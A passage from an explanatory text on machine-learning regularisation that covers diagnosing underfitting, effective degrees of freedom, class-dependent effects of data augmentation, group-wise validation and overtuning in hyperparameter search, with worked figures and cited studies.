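At λ = 100, the classifier has a training error of 19.0% and a held-out error of 20.1%. A high training error with a small gap is the usual sign of underfitting, but noisy labels and failed optimisation can produce the same numbers.

The easiest check is to relax the penalty. Reducing it from 100 to 10 lowers both training and held-out error, so at least some of the error at 100 comes from underfitting. If training error had fallen while held-out error rose, the weaker penalty would mostly have let the learner fit noise. If training error had hardly moved, the model class might be too small or the optimiser might be stuck. For a large neural network, training without a penalty on fifty examples is a quick way to tell which. Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit tens of thousands of random labels, so a large network that can't fit fifty real ones probably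 has an optimisation problem.

A more flexible learner can help rule out noise. If boosted decision trees reach a held-out error of 17.0% on the same data, at least 3 points of the 20.1% can't be due to wrong labels. If they do no better than 20%, the labels may be noisy, the inputs may lack the necessary information, or there may be too few examples for a flexible learner to do better.

A learning curve, which plots error against the number of training examples, can separate the last possibility from the others. Here are two penalties compared in this way, each kept in fixed proportion to the average training error:

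| Examples | λ = 100, training | λ = 100, held-out | λ = 1, training | λ = 1, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.0% | 24.5% | 5.0% | 31.0% |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| 100,000 | 19.4% | 19.5% | 16.2% | 17.0% |

With the strong penalty (λ = 100), the two errors have nearly met by 10,000 examples, and ten times as much data brings almost no improvement. Held-out error with the weak penalty (λ = 1) is still falling steeply at that point. The strong penalty does slightly better at 10,000 examples, but by 100,000 it is clearly preventing the model from learning a pattern that the data can support. Someone who has only 10,000 examples can train on 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 and see which penalty's held-out error is still falling, though extending a curve beyond the data is guesswork. If both curves flatten at the same level, noise or missing information is the more likely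 cause of the remaining error.

### Comparing different kinds of pressure

A ridge penalty of 100 and a price of 0.006 per leaf in a decision tree are not on the same scale. Effective degrees of freedom, the kind of effective parameter count that Curth and colleagues used to re-examine double descent, offer a common one. Their definition is

sum over training examples of covariance(fitted value, outcome) / noise variance

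For many methods, the effective degrees of freedom can be found by changing each outcome by one unit, measuring how far its own fitted value moves, and adding up the movements. If the learner predicts the average of n outcomes everywhere, each fitted value moves by 1/n, so the total is 1. If it memorises every outcome, each fitted value moves by a full unit, so the total is n. In ridge regression, the total is the sum of the shrinkage factors. The earlier example with 20 predictors and 100 observations has 20 effective degrees of freedom at λ = 0, 10 at λ = 100 and 1.8 at λ = 1,000. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) uses this measure to show how a ridge model with more predictors than observations can behave like a small model.

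The measure also predicts overfitting. *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) recounts Bradley Efron's 2004 result linking it to the difference between test and training error. For squared error on new outcomes at the same inputs, the expected difference is

2 × noise variance × effective degrees of freedom / n

which is 0.8 for the ridge example at λ = 100. For neural networks, the same paper estimates the measure by perturbing the training outcomes and recording how much the network's output changes. Yates and colleagues give a version for models that assign probabilities: the log-likelihood on the training data minus the cross-validated log-likelihood.

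Searching for a model also uses up degrees of freedom. If a learner picks the best of 20 uncorrelated predictors, none of which has any effect, the fitted model has one coefficient but about 4.9 effective degrees of freedom, because the choice of predictor also depends on the noise. *Effective Degrees of Freedom: A Flawed Metaphor* (2013) points out that effective degrees of freedom can measure complexity only if they rise whenever a method is allowed more complex fits, which needs checking for methods that search.

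With a common scale, we can plot held-out error against complexity and draw one curve for each method. For the lasso, the effective degrees of freedom equal the expected number of non-zero coefficients. The next table takes the lasso at its best setting in two of the earlier examples and compares it with ridge regression at the same complexity:

| True coefficients | Effective degrees of freedom | Excess error, lasso | Excess error, ridge |
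|---|---|---|---|
| 1 equal to 0.89, 19 zero | 4.1 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| All 20 equal to 0.2 | 12.8 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

The two methods are equally flexible in each row, but their errors differ greatly because they allocate that flexibility differently. A penalty can therefore be the wrong type, as well as too strong or too weak.

For evolved programs, size can be the measure of complexity on the horizontal axis. Gagné and colleagues tested only the most accurate programs of each size on their validation data, partly so that few programs would have a chance to be selected by luck.

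### What an average hides

Different parts of a data set can have different turning points. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun studied this in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a standard image network on randomly cropped copies of the photographs. Training on crops favours functions that give the same output whichever part of an image they see, and smaller crops favour them more strongly.

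Allowing crops as small as 8% of the image improved average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%, averaged over 20 training runs. Some classes lose their identifying features when half the image is gone, while others remain recognisable from almost any fragment. Weight decay also helped some classes and harmed others, although it is not based on any knowledge about images.

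The harm can carry over to other tasks. When Balestriero and colleagues reused the network's features to classify species in another dataset, the cropping used in the original training lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

With the 8% setting, overall accuracy was 77.14%. Choosing the crop size with the best average accuracy raised this only to 77.29%, whereas using the best network for each class would give 79.37%. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the same images were used to choose the best networks and to measure their accuracy. The number of harmed classes is also uncertain. When each class was tested statistically, cropping appeared to harm 4.5% of classes at 95% confidence, about as many as chance alone could produce. At 99% confidence, the share was 2.6%, which is more than chance would explain.

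Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* that much of the apparent harm from augmentation came from ambiguous labels. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and cropping mostly changes which of the two the network predicts. When every correct label was accepted, the average accuracy loss on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping was the best setting.

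Some of the harm was real. A tight crop of a car can show little except a wheel, so the network learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel. This explains why a remedy that Balestriero and colleagues had tried, turning off cropping for the harmed classes, did not work. The wheel class suffers from the way the network trains on cars, so Kirichenko and colleagues reduced the cropping for classes that the network had begun to predict too often:

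| Cropping | All classes | 50 worst-affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for all | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for all | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Going from mild to strong cropping for every class lowers accuracy on the worst-affected classes by 5.2 points. Because they make up only a twentieth of the total, this lowers the average by 0.26 points, and the gain of 2.5 points elsewhere outweighs it. Anyone who cares about particular classes therefore needs a separate error curve for each. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to methods that blend two training images, and *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that narrows the differences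 between classes on five data sets.

Separate curves still can't reveal a shortcut if the held-out data come from the same source as the training data. In the earlier water-bird example, most of the held-out photographs would also have water in the background, and cross-validation might select the penalty that makes the classifier rely most on that background. A classifier that relied on Marty and colleagues' watermarks would also go undetected.

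Splitting the data by source can help. For example, a team with scans from six hospitals can train on five and test on the sixth, repeating this until each hospital has been left out once. Yates and colleagues recommend leaving out whole groups when the aim is to predict for new ones, and leaving gaps between training and test data when neighbouring observations resemble each other. Random folds put near-copies in both the training and test data, which makes memorising look like good prediction and favours too weak a penalty. But leaving out a hospital reveals only shortcuts that differ between hospitals, so the test won't detect a misleading marker that all six use.

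### Trying too many settings

Choosing λ from five values rarely does much harm, but modern searches may compare hundreds of combinations of settings, and some will fit the validation data well by luck. If 100 settings all have a true error of 20% and each has its own validation set of 1,000 examples, the lowest measured error will be about 16.8% on average. The effect is smaller when the settings share a validation set, because their measured errors then rise and fall together.

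An optimistic score does no harm if the chosen setting is as good as the rest. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore measure how much test performance is lost during a search. At any point in the search, the incumbent is the setting with the best validation score so far. They define overtuning as the final incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent, and divide this by the largest improvement in test error during the search. If the incumbent's test error starts at 25%, falls to 20% and ends at 21%, the search has lost a fifth of its gain.

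A reanalysis of searches from seven large studies excluded the nearly 40% in which tuning had barely improved test performance at any point. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. But about 10% ended with a setting that predicted worse than the first one tried. One study had almost no overtuning, while more than half the searches in two others showed some.

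In a closer analysis of 14,400 searches, each with 500 settings, overtuning became more likely as a search went on, though the effect levelled off. Flexible learners were more prone to it than a penalised linear model. Increasing the data from 500 examples to 5,000 cut the odds of overtuning by about 47%, and replacing a single validation set with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation cut them by about 38%. Stopping the search early helped only a little in these data. Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which reserving extra data for the final choice made predictions worse because it left less for the search.

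Researchers can easily undercount the settings they compare. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) argues that choices made while preparing the data, such as how to handle missing values, can be tuned and overfitted in the same way as an algorithm's hyperparameters. A researcher who tries ten ways of cleaning the data with each of five values of λ has compared 50 settings.

The test set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's error only if it was not used to choose the model. Nested cross-validation keeps the same separation when comparing whole tuning procedures. It repeats the entire search inside each training portion and uses the outer fold only to measure the result. Occasional lapses in this separation may matter less than one would expect. Schneider and colleagues cite a large study of Kaggle, a platform for prediction contests, that found little evidence of substantial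 overfitting even though entrants repeatedly check their scores on the same public test data.
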